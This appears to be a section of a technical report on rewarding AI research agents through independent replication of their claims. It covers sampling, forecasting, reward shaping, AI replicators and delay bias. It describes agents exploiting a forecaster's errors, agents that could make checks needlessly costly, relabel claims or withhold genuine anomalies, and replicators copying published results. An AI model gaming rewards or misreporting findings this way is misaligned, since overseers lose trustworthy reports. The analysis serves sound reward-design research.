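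Later work on *monitored Markov decision processes* covers a broader problem, in which a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. A replication gate would fit this description if the agent could influence which claims replicators check.

Both measurements and verdicts cost money. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent always receives its reward, minus a deduction each time it measures the state of its surroundings. One test environment simulates a junior scientist who heats or cools a sealed container until it holds the right mixture of ice, water and vapour. The agent takes readings at first, learns what each action does, and gradually replaces the readings with its own predictions. Across four small environments, it learned about as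 fast as standard methods and kept more reward after the deductions.

Recording predictions instead of taking measurements is a sensible way to save money in a familiar environment, but a bad way to look for law violations. An agent that has weighed a hundred sealed flasks and seen no change in mass will predict no change in the next one. If it records that prediction instead of using the balance, it will never discover a reaction in which the mass does change.

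### Checking a random share of claims

Another way to spend less is to replicate a random share ρ of claims and pay more for each confirmation. The agent receives R/ρ if replicators check its claim and confirm it, and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is

ρ · q · (R/ρ) = qR

which is the same as if replicators checked every claim. The variance is the average of the squared reward minus the square of the average reward:

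ρ · q · (R/ρ)² − (qR)² = qR²/ρ − q²R²

Suppose q is 0.10 and R is 100. Checking every claim gives each one a 10% chance of earning 100, with a variance of 1,000 − 100 = 900. Checking only one claim in ten gives each a 1% chance of earning 1,000, which raises the variance to 10,000 − 100 = 9,900.

The extra noise cancels the saving in replications. When every claim was checked, the learner had to average nine labelled verdicts to bring the noise down to the size of the average reward. It now needs 99 claims, and replicators check about ten of them. The same precision therefore takes slightly more replications than before and 11 times as much work from the agent. Groups of attempts also become less useful, because the chance that no attempt in a group of eight earns a reward rises from 43% to 92%.

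So random checking makes sense for an agent that already makes more claims than anyone can check, but not for one that could simply make fewer. It limits the number of replications while leaving the agent a reason to be careful with every claim. The random draw has to come after the agent has committed to its claims. Otherwise the agent could save its careful work for the claims it knows replicators will check.

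Random checking also weakens a charge for replication. If the designer deducts c only when a check happens, the average charge for an instrument claim falls from 50 to 5. Without discounting, the claim's value rises from −40 to 5, and the agent breaks even at a q of 0.05 instead of 0.50. To discourage weak claims as strongly as before, the designer would have to multiply the charge by ten.

### Forecasting the verdict

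A forecast of q costs much less than a replication. SCORE, the programme behind the social-science replication rates given earlier, also tested how well people and machines could predict replication outcomes. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that a group making predictions through structured discussion was right 76% of the time and a group trading in prediction markets was right 78% of the time, each by the measure that favoured its method most. About half of the papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. None of the three automated methods, which included a prediction market with bots as traders, was consistently effective.

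A forecaster with that accuracy could be a useful filter. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims with a q of 0.10, and the forecaster correctly classifies 78% of the claims that would pass and 78% of those that would fail. It approves 78 of the 100 that would pass and 198 of the 900 that would fail. If replicators check only these 276 claims, the number of checks per confirmation falls from 10 to about 3.5, but the agent loses 22 rewards it should have earned. Using the forecast as the verdict would be far worse, because 198 of the 276 rewards would go to claims that replicators would have rejected.

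Filtering claims by forecast may work less well for law violations. Forecasters have good reason to doubt any claim that an established law fails, so when they are wrong, it is likely to be about the few genuine violations. Before the parity violation results came out, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli was ready to bet a large sum that Wu would find no asymmetry, so a gate that relied on his forecast would never have checked the claim.

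Forecasts also get worse when an agent trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, an agent proposed changes to the way a small language model is trained. Testing every proposal in a typical run of the agent's training would have required 25,600 real experiments and cost more than $16 million, so its reward came mainly from the predictions of a second language model, GPT-6-sol. The predictions were based on the records of 100 real experiments. At three points during the agent's training, the researchers tested the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records, bringing the total to 200 real experiments.

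In real tests on new tasks, the trained agent's proposals gained on average more than twice as much as those GPT-6-sol made without any records. But the records had to be updated. When the researchers left the original 100 unchanged, the forecaster's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 0.72 to 0.37 by the end of training, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. With updates, it was still 0.61.

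During training, the agent had learned to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. In one case, the forecaster predicted a gain from a change to the optimiser, the part of training that adjusts a model's weights, but the change made the model worse. The share of the agent's proposals for that model that used the change rose from 30% to 79% without updates, but fell to 8% with them. Testing the top-rated proposals gave an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, compared with 10.8 for random proposals.

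Keeping a gate's forecaster up to date this way would be difficult. Three rounds of instrument checks would take 600 days, and the agent would train against old forecasts in the meantime. There are also very few confirmed law violations for a forecaster to learn from.

### Paying early without changing the best policy

A forecast can still give the agent some reward before the verdict, as long as the designer later takes it back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general condition in 1999. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, the designer adds

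γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Each situation's potential enters once as a gain, when the agent arrives, and once as a deduction, when it leaves. After discounting, these cancel, so over a trajectory of T steps the additions sum to

γ^T · Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If every trajectory ends with a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy from that starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

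For a gate, the potential could be R times the forecast while a claim is unresolved, and zero before the claim and after the verdict. The agent then gets an early reward when it makes the claim, and a deduction at the verdict cancels that early reward, as with the step rewards described earlier.

Rewarding only a high forecast leaves out the deduction. The table compares an honest claim, whose forecast and q are both 0.10, with a persuasive but weak claim, whose forecast is 0.90 and whose q is 0.01.

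| Reward rule | Average for the honest claim | Average for the persuasive claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10 | 1 |
| Forecast paid as a bonus | 20 | 91 |
| Forecast used as a potential | 10 | 1 |

The bonus makes the persuasive claim worth more than four times as much as the honest one, so the agent would learn to make claims that persuade the forecaster.

The formula also solves the earlier problem of deducting an advance when rewards are discounted over time. With γ at 0.99 per day and a potential of 30, the agent gains 29.7 at the claim, loses 0.3 on each day of waiting, and loses 30 at the verdict. The discounted sum is zero however long the wait. But if the run ends before the verdict, the designer must still deduct the 30, or the agent will gain reward from claims made just before the end.

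Reward shaping can speed up methods that learn from individual steps, such as temporal-difference learning. It doesn't help an algorithm like GRPO when each attempt is scored only by its undiscounted total reward, because any reward advanced early is deducted later, which leaves the total unchanged. It also doesn't reduce the number of replications needed, since the final reward still depends on the verdict.

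To run fewer replications, the designer can use forecasts to choose which claims to check. Replicators check each claim with its own probability ρ, and the agent receives R/ρ if they confirm it. As long as every ρ is above zero, the average reward is still qR, so a bad forecast makes the reward noisier but doesn't bias it. For a fixed budget, the noise is lowest when ρ is proportional to √(q/c). If all claims have the same q, replicators should check an archive claim about seven times as often as an instrument claim.

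The saving from this is modest. Suppose half of an agent's claims have a q of 0.19, the other half have a q of 0.01, and all cost the same to check. With a budget for one check in ten, replicators should check about 16% of the stronger claims and 4% of the weaker ones. The variance falls from 9,900 to about 7,100, so the original variance could be reached with 28% fewer replications. This assumes perfect forecasts, so real forecasts would save less.

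### AI replicators

AI agents could reduce the cost of the replications themselves. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* introduces one such agent, Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding model. Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. Each task gave it a paper with one results figure blanked out, and an hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the experiment behind the figure, usually on a smaller scale. An AI judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to science.

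The judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 means identical rankings), although the experts' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.30. The scoring is a more serious problem for a gate, because part of the score depended on how well the replication supported the paper's claim. That is reasonable for training on well-known papers, but a replicator rewarded for supporting claims may learn to confirm false ones. Faraday also failed to replicate several results that its developers had good reason to trust.

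A test of AI replicators for use in a gate needs claims that failed replication as well as claims that held up. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 claims that human teams had already tested with new data in SCORE. The best agent, based on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the human team on 15 of them. The paper gives two different counts of successes and failures, but its scores fit only 14 successes and 5 failures, so an agent that confirmed every claim would have been right 14 times.

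The scores also imply that the GPT-5 agent rejected all five failed claims and confirmed 10 of the 14 successful ones. That is a power of 0.71 with no false confirmations, which is better for a gate than confirming everything. However, five failed claims are too few to establish a low rate of false confirmations. An agent that wrongly confirmed 45% of false claims would have about a 5% chance of getting all five right.

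The agents ran code well but were poor at finding new data. Each model found all the datasets it needed for at most 3 of the 19 claims, and Nguyen and colleagues supplied the data for the later stages. All the claims were observational, so none required a physical experiment. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and later ones may do better.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data instead. For each of 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced, they extracted a description of the methods and asked agents to write the analysis without seeing the original code or results. Depending on the agent, 78 to 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as in the paper. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68%. For the best agent, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence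 intervals. These figures exclude the coefficients that agents failed to produce, about 18% of the total.

Many of the errors came from papers that didn't describe their methods fully, which is another reason for a gate to require complete records. Kohler and colleagues found in early trials that agents that could see the published results often copied them. A gate should therefore hide the claimed result from an AI replicator until the replicator has finished its own analysis. Because all 48 papers were reproducible, the study doesn't show whether the agents would have caught a wrong result. Even a perfect reproduction would carry over any error in the original data.

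Rerunning an analysis is cheap because someone else has already paid for the measurements. Data and code cost almost nothing to copy, many agents can work on them at once, and a failed run can start again within minutes. One of Faraday's attempts used about $2 of processor time, even at the $14.21 an hour that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* assumes for a newer chip. Calls to the coding model cost extra. The cancer project spent more than $50,000 per study because its teams had to obtain cells and animals, wait for tumours to grow, and often start again when the tumours didn't grow.

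The low cost depends on good records. The Center for Open Science reports that teams in SCORE at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers that shared both data and code, but only 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. An agent that keeps complete records could make an archive claim checkable for a few dollars. Its records would help much less with the instrument claim, since replicators would still need a second apparatus and time to run it.

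## Whether agents come to favour claims that are cheap to replicate

An agent that learns from the gate's rewards may come to favour archive claims because they take less time and money to check, even if instrument claims are equally likely to be right.

The argument that agents drift towards claims that are quick or inexpensive to check has four premises. First, claims differ in how long they take to check and how much the check costs. Second, the agent can tell roughly which claims are which, as it surely can if checking one means opening a file and checking another means booking an apparatus. Third, the agent can't pursue every claim, so pursuing more of one kind means pursuing fewer of the other. Fourth, training follows the rewards that arrive, regardless of a confirmed claim's scientific value. Discounting, the checking budget or the order in which verdicts arrive can then cause the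 drift, and a designer who removes one of these causes may leave the other two.

### Slow rewards are worth less

With late payment and γ at 0.99 per day, an archive claim is worth 9.80 to the agent and an instrument claim 1.34. For the instrument claim to match the archive claim, its reward would have to be

100 × 0.99² / 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 732

If the agent also pays for the check, the figure rises to about 4,390.

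Discounting is the easiest cause to remove. With γ at 0.9999 per day, a reward of 102 would be enough, though learning becomes very noisy at that setting. A late label removes the discount altogether.

### A fixed budget buys more cheap verdicts

Suppose the designer uses late labels, pays for all the checks and has 1,000 units to spend. That budget covers either 1,000 archive checks, which yield about 100 confirmations, or 20 instrument checks, which yield about 2. The average reward per checked claim is 10 in both cases, so comparing only these averages would not lead a learner to favour either kind of claim.

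Agents come to favour claims that are cheap to replicate if the designer treats unchecked claims as failures. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 claims of each kind and the designer splits the budget evenly between them, which pays for 500 archive checks and 10 instrument checks. Archive claims then earn an average of 5 units each, and instrument claims earn 0.1. The designer can avoid this by leaving unchecked claims out of training, or by dividing the reward by the chance of a check, as in the random-checking scheme.

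A slower effect remains even then. To tell a method with a q of 0.10 from one with a q of 0.05, the agent needs about 220 verdicts on each for the difference to be twice its standard error. That takes 440 units for archive claims and 22,000 for instrument claims. The agent can therefore improve its archive work with less than half of one budget, but it would need 22 budgets to improve its instrument work in the same way. If practice raises the archive claim's q to 0.20, archive claims will earn twice as much, and training will favour them for a reason that didn't exist at the start.

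### Quick verdicts arrive first

For the first 200 days, every verdict the agent receives is about an archive claim. Suppose it starts out choosing archive claims, instrument claims and silence equally often, and training leaves out claims still awaiting a verdict. Archive claims earn 10 on average and silence earns nothing, so the updates make archive claims more likely and silence less likely. No update concerns instrument claims directly, but their probability can still change because the three probabilities must add up to one.

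In the simplest policy-gradient model, which keeps one adjustable score per option, the instrument claim's score doesn't change on average during this period. By the time archive claims have risen from 33% of choices to 87%, instrument claims have fallen from 33% to 12%, before any of them has received a verdict. When those verdicts arrive, their rewards also average 10, so training doesn't reverse the change, and the agent keeps favouring archive claims even though both options earn the same average reward. If instrument claims had the higher q, the agent would eventually shift back, but slowly, because it would be making few of them.

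The early verdicts on claims can also be misleading. Joulani and colleagues' result, which kept the loss from delay additive, assumes that the delay is unrelated to whether a claim succeeds. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. If failures come back sooner than successes, the results seen so far make an option look worse than it is. The bias can run in opposite directions for different options, so the best one may look like the worst.

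A gate could easily produce this pattern. Suppose an instrument claim needs two consecutive confirmations, each taking 200 days. A claim that fails the first check gets its verdict on day 200, while a successful one takes until day 400, so every verdict before day 400 is a failure. The bias may go the other way with archive claims. Replicators can record a success as soon as their analysis agrees with the agent's, but they may spend weeks looking for their own mistakes before they record a failure.

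Lancewicki and colleagues simulated an extreme case with three options over 60,000 rounds. Feedback on the best option's successes and the other two options' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. The standard UCB algorithm favoured the worse options at first and never made up the loss. Another standard method, successive elimination, tries all the remaining options equally often and drops any that look clearly inferior, and it permanently dropped the best one.

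Their remedy is to calculate a range for each option, with a lower estimate that counts every missing result as a failure and an upper estimate that counts them all as successes. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 instrument claims, and replicators have confirmed 30, rejected 570 and not yet finished the other 400. The naive estimate of q is 30/600, or 5%. The range is 3% to 43%, before adding the usual margin for chance, so the learner can't yet conclude that instrument claims are worse than archive claims, at 10%.

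This caution takes time. If two kinds of claim differ in q by 0.05, the extra loss in Lancewicki and colleagues' guarantee depends on how long it takes for 98.75% of the verdicts to arrive, which is about 876 days if delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 days. If more than 1.25% of verdicts never arrive, the guarantee gives no useful bound on the loss. In the cancer replication project, researchers never finished 26 of the 76 experiments they began in the laboratory.

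### Two training systems with related safeguards

A similar head start appears in ordinary language-model training. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large language model trained for long tasks such as coding and office work. Its training is asynchronous, and short attempts finish first. If the algorithm used attempts in the order they finished, it would begin with mostly short ones and might learn a false connection between length and reward.

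Upstage generates several batches of attempts before the first update, which gives long attempts time to finish. It then sorts the attempts into bins by length and draws the oldest one from each bin, so that every batch contains both short and long attempts. The report doesn't measure how large the bias would have been without these steps.

The equivalent for a gate would be to wait for the first instrument verdicts and then put both kinds of claim into every batch. But Upstage also drops any attempt in which too little of the text comes from recent versions of the policy. Like the staleness filter described earlier, that rule would remove instrument claims despite the bins.

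*A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published example of a safeguard against drifting towards easy rewards. QFANG, a model developed at Microsoft Research, writes laboratory instructions for a given chemical reaction. During reinforcement learning, a program compares each step with the recorded procedure and gives one point for the right type of action, such as adding, filtering or distilling, and up to two more for the details. Some types earn points more easily than others, so Liu and colleagues expected that the model might start to overuse the easier ones.

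They therefore added a bonus for neglected types. If an action makes up a share p of the recorded steps and a smaller share p′ of the model's steps, the bonus is

(p − p′) / p

provided it exceeds a threshold. If distilling accounts for 4% of recorded steps but only 1% of the model's, each distillation step it predicts earns an extra 0.75. Liu and colleagues present the drift as a risk and report no measurement of it in their main results. Their correction also depends on knowing the right shares from more than 900,000 recorded reactions. Nobody knows what share of an agent's claims ought to be instrument claims.

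### Cancer trials: the best evidence from people

Drug companies also choose between quick and slow confirmation. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that patients live longer with it. Showing this takes much less time when most patients die within a year than when most survive for a decade.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) illustrates the difference with two prostate cancer trials. A company funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

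To find out whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues combined that agency's registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records from US cancer registries. They divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups, such as early lung cancer, and counted the trials open to patients in each group. They couldn't observe how long unrun trials would have taken, so they used the five-year survival rate as a stand-in for trial length.

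| Stage of cancer | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | very low | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized (not spread) | about 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | no cancer yet | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The figure was between 9 and 11% after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost. The pattern also held when Budish and colleagues compared different stages of the same cancer.

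Companies may avoid early cancers for other reasons, such as weaker demand or harder science. Blood cancers offer a test of this because the FDA accepts *surrogate endpoints* for them. These are early measurements, such as blood cell counts, that stand in for survival, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live a long time. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and the number of trials for them rose with survival instead of falling.

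Blood cancers did not have more trials where survival is short and a surrogate saves little time, although they should have if they were simply easier to study. This is good evidence that demand and scientific difficulty don't explain the whole pattern, but something peculiar to long-lasting blood cancers still could. The comparison also doesn't separate delay from cost, because a shorter trial is usually cheaper too.

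A preference for quick trials may be reasonable, since patients also benefit when a treatment arrives sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each ten-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and privately funded ones by 13.0%, so the private decline was about 50% larger. (The paper's figure of 35% comes from dividing the 4.4-point gap by the private figure.) The registry named the sponsor for only about half of the trials. Public agencies may have been filling gaps that companies left, which would exaggerate the difference, or testing new uses of companies' drugs, which would reduce it.

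All six drugs and vaccines that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or public money.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the pattern. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at stage III. But these cancers are also very common and have large markets. Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, so a list of the most-studied cancers doesn't refute their result.

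### From drug companies to a trained agent

Budish and colleagues propose two reasons why companies might respond to delay more strongly than society should. One is that managers may be too impatient, which corresponds to a low γ. The other is that a US patent lasts 20 years and usually starts before the trials do, so a drug that needs an 18-year trial has only two years of protection left. The patent term works like a gate's deadline for giving reward. Budish and colleagues can't determine which reason matters more, but a gate could have either problem or both.

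The size of the effect doesn't carry over to agents. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the delay by one year would raise research investment by 7 to 23%. With γ at 0.99 per day, an extra year of delay reduces a reward's value by 97%. These are different quantities, but an agent with that discount factor discounts delayed rewards far more heavily than a drug company does.

The causes also differ: a company deliberately avoids a delay it predicts, while an agent could drift towards archive claims without predicting anything, because verdicts on them are more numerous and arrive first. The cancer study suggests that a faster check, if valid, can restore interest in work that would otherwise take too long, but it provides no evidence about how the number or timing of verdicts affects an agent.

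### Why cheap checking may be a virtue

One objection is that scientists should prefer claims that others can easily check. Replicators find mistakes in them sooner and can test many more of them with the same money. Important claims can also be quick to check, as when physicists confirmed parity violation within days.

But the solar neutrino deficit was also important, and confirming it took 21 years. Two famous cases can't show whether important violations tend to be easy or hard to confirm. The easy ones may run out first, because other teams can find them in the same archives, although an easy test can go undone for years, as the test of parity did.

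How strongly the agent *should* prefer cheap checks depends on whether money for checking or the agent's time is scarce. Let W be the value to the designer of a confirmed claim. If money is scarce, the designer should rank claims by qW/c. An archive claim with a W of 100 gives 10 units of value per unit spent, so an instrument claim with the same q would need a W of 5,000 to match it. If the agent's time is scarce, the designer should compare qW − c for each claim, and the instrument claim needs a W of only 590. Neither calculation includes waiting time.

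Agents should therefore sometimes strongly prefer archive claims. But if labels arrive late, rewards are equal and the agent is not charged for checks, it has no direct reason to avoid instrument claims, even if each check wastes 40 units of the designer's money.

The preference becomes a distortion when the agent's figures differ from the designer's. Similarly, in Budish and colleagues' model, delay does no special harm if it reduces the private and social value of a project at the same rate. A designer whose real discount factor is 0.9999 per day would value an instrument claim about 2% less than an archive claim because of the longer wait. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 would value it 86% less. As the archive runs out of violations, that agent would keep making archive claims until their q had fallen from 0.10 to about 0.014.

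Equal rewards for unequal discoveries cause another distortion, because the agent can't learn from them which discoveries are worth more.

The most harmful distortion occurs when a cheap check is also a weak one. Suppose replicators of archive claims reuse the agent's data, so they confirm 20% of false claims instead of 5%. With the earlier figures for real violations and power, q rises from 0.10 to 0.24. Archive claims then earn more than twice as much, but the share of confirmed claims that are real falls from 53% to 22%. The agent would shift towards weakly checked claims, and the resulting rise in confirmations would look like progress.

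Cancer research has examples of both kinds of quick check. Survival rose more for blood cancers than for others between 1973 and 2003, and the gap was widest where surrogate measures saved the most time, which suggests they led to useful drugs. But *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* criticises regulators for accepting measures, such as tumour shrinkage, that don't reliably predict benefit to patients. A designer should therefore test the quick check against the slower one on a sample of claims before relying on it.

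### Scaling the reward to delay or cost

One remedy is to give slow claims larger rewards. Dividing each reward by γ^D cancels the discount exactly, so a confirmed archive claim would receive a reward of 102 and a confirmed instrument claim 746. This makes sense only when the reward itself arrives late. With late labels there is no discount to cancel, and the larger reward would push the agent towards slow claims.

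If the designer sets the reward by category, the agent gains by filing quick claims as slow ones. An archive claim that passed as an instrument claim would be worth about 73 to the agent instead of 10. Setting the reward by the actual delay prevents this, but it removes any reason to avoid a long wait and soon gives absurd results, such as about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ units for a verdict after ten years. It's simpler to raise γ and accept some extra noise.

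US patent law only partly compensates for delay. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives some drugs an extra half-year of patent for each year in clinical trials, up to five years. Budish and colleagues argue that the best policy would give slow projects more protection after approval than quick ones, but they don't consider how companies might exploit such a rule. Partial compensation has the advantage that an agent would still lose reward by dragging out a check. A gate that cancelled half the discount would make an archive claim worth 9.90 and an instrument claim 3.66.

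Scaling rewards to cost is riskier, because the agent can often make a check more expensive. It could leave out its code, describe its methods vaguely or state the claim for conditions that only a rare instrument can produce. Suppose the agent bears the checking cost c and earns 100 + 10c for a confirmed claim. If the probability of confirmation, q, is 0.10 and rewards are not discounted, an archive claim and an instrument claim both have an expected value of 10, so the agent has no reason to favour the one that is cheaper to check.

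But each extra unit of resources used to check a claim takes one unit from the agent and returns 10q units on average. If q is 0.10, the agent breaks even. For a strong claim with a q of 0.50, it gains a net four units for every unit used needlessly. The agent would therefore learn to make its best claims take the most resources to check.

The designer can weaken this incentive by having someone else estimate the cost of the cheapest adequate check and basing the reward on that estimate instead of the bill. Claims that arrive without full records should get no supplement. The agent could still look for claims whose cost the estimator tends to overstate, so the designer would occasionally need to compare the estimates with real bills. It would be safer to base a larger reward on the importance of the law and the size of the claimed failure, because withholding records increases neither. The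 agent might then exaggerate the failure, however.

### Separate budgets and held-back verdicts

The designer can instead reserve part of the checking budget for each kind of claim. An even split of 1,000 units covers 500 archive checks, which yield about 50 confirmations, and 10 instrument checks, which yield about 1. That is about half as many confirmations as spending everything on the archive. If the designer runs equal numbers of each check, 1,000 units cover only 19 of each kind and yield about 4 confirmations in total.

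Seeing equal numbers of results from each option helps a learner compare them. Lancewicki and colleagues tested this with ten options, where results for the best one were visible only 10% of the time. A method that kept choosing each option until it had seen enough results earned more than one that chose every option equally often. But that method is for cases where an option's successes and failures are equally likely to be visible.

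If part of the budget is reserved for instrument claims, training should also compare each instrument claim only with other instrument claims, so that more frequent archive rewards can't make instrument work look below average. However, the agent may fill the instrument quota with weak claims because the checks are guaranteed, or relabel archive claims as instrument claims to escape competition. The designer should define the categories by the adequate check that needs the fewest resources, and let part of the quota go unspent when the claims are poor.

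The designer could remove the head start directly by holding archive verdicts until day 200 and releasing both kinds together. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 1,000 claims a day and begins with a careless method, this raises the possible loss on archive claims from 18,000 units to 1.8 million. It also postpones penalties, which makes careless archive claims more attractive. With late payment, a false-report penalty of 10 counts for 9.8 if it comes after two days but only 1.3 if it comes after 200.

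A less burdensome arrangement is for the designer to decide at the start of each investigation whether the agent will work on the archive or the apparatus. The agent can then use archive verdicts as soon as they arrive to improve its archive work, without using them to choose between the two. Once enough apparatus verdicts have arrived, the designer can change the share of investigations assigned to each, and has to judge how much a slow discovery is worth. Within each assignment, the agent can still choose the claim that is easiest to check.

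## Whether agents stop reporting genuine anomalies

An agent that avoids instrument claims can still report what it finds in the archive, or it can stop making claims altogether, including claims about genuine violations. A designer who sees only the reports can't tell whether the agent failed to notice an anomaly, noticed it but carried on with its original plan, or established that the law fails and left this out of its report.

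A gate's penalties and charges apply only to claims, but training can also change the decisions that lead to those claims. If claims about the apparatus earn no reward, the experiments behind them earn none either, and an agent with other work to do will learn to skip those experiments.

### Agents that see an anomaly and carry on

Even without a gate, current agents often fail to follow up on what they see. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 language models in LongChang, a set of 15 simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. One room has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly or balls swapping colours when they touch. A model has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects and to build apparatus such as a pendulum. The model is told to explore freely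 and report what it learns, but not that any law might be altered. A discovery counts only if a language-model judge finds that the report identifies the altered law and that the experiments support the report's claims.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages fit three runs per room, which would make this 7 of 42 runs. Astra's evidence was nearly always sound, but it usually established only part of a law. In one run it showed that red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. A gate that rewards confirmed discrepancies would reward some of Astra's partial findings, so Astra's discovery rate understates how often it found something worth reporting.

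In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one started moving by itself. Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball reset the delay, and found the law. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash observed a similar restart and went on with its planned tests.

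Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help. Astra still stopped after about 40 and made discoveries in 14.3% of runs. When Astra was told in the prompt that laws might be altered and given a clue about the room, the rate rose to 28.6%, though with so few runs chance could explain the increase. When Astra couldn't build apparatus, the rate fell to 4.8%.

Some agents made the opposite error in the room with ordinary physics. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from this room because they claimed an altered law that didn't exist or explained ordinary behaviour without adequate evidence. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. The judge accepted all of Astra's reports from this room and rejected all of those from GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, neither of which discovered an altered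 law elsewhere. An agent can therefore send replicators many false anomalies and still miss the real ones.

In LongChang, the models must decide for themselves that something needs explaining. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removed that step by telling agents to discover the laws of a simulated universe and warning them that these might differ from ours. An agent places test particles in one of 22 worlds, sees how they move, and after several rounds submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. One agent missed a force that changed with time because it had measured the particles at too few moments. They also cite an analysis by Ríos-García and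 colleagues, who found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of reasoning traces.

The two benchmarks can't be compared to measure how much the instruction helps, because they use different models, worlds and pass marks. But the scores in DiscoverPhysics suggest that many failures would remain even if every agent knew it should look for a violation. Neither benchmark tests a replication gate, since neither involved training the models or making a reward depend on independent confirmation. The models also had no reason to hide a finding, so the benchmarks provide no evidence about whether they would hide one if they did.

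### When silence pays better than reporting

As before, a claim is worth γ^D · [qR − (1 − q)F] − c to the agent, and staying silent is worth zero. In the basic gate, where F and c are zero, even a claim with a q of 0.001 is worth 0.1 before discounting. The agent therefore has no reason to hide a genuine anomaly, and replicators should expect many weak claims.

Suppose the designer deducts F at the verdict when a claim fails, but still pays for the checks. Reporting then pays only if qR is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

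q > F / (R + F)

With R at 100 and F at 20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 0.17. The delay doesn't affect the threshold because discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty equally. An average claim, with a q of 0.10, now has an expected loss of 8 units before discounting, so the agent should report only anomalies that are more likely than average to pass.

If the agent also pays c when it makes the claim, discounting doesn't shrink that payment, and the threshold becomes

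q > (c/γ^D + F) / (R + F)

| Who pays for the check (F = 20) | Threshold, archive claim | Threshold, instrument claim |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Agent, with γ at 0.99 per day | 0.18 | 3.28 |
| Agent, without discounting | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Reporting would require a probability of at least 3.28, which is impossible, so an agent that loses reward for checks and discounts at this rate would never report a failure it saw on its own apparatus.

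The delay cancels out of the threshold only if confirmations and failures take equally long. In the earlier case, failures come back after 200 days and confirmations after 400, so discounting shrinks the reward more than the penalty. Even with free checks, this raises the threshold from 0.17 to 0.60.

### A real anomaly that replicators would miss

The threshold applies to the chance of confirmation, so an agent can be certain that an anomaly is real and still do better by staying silent. The table uses the earlier formula for q to show how sure the agent must be that the anomaly is real before reporting is the better choice. The values are for a false-confirmation rate of 0.05, F = 20 and checks that take nothing from the agent's reward.

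| Power of the replication | Probability of being real needed to report |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.15 | never worth reporting |

The earlier replication with 123 observations would have a power of only about 0.14 to detect a correlation of 0.08. An agent that knew the correlation was real would lose 3.2 units on average by reporting it. The penalty therefore discourages reports of small effects most. A deadline can also discourage reports of large effects. If missing a ten-year limit carried a penalty, an agent in Raymond Davis's position in 1968 would have done better to stay silent.

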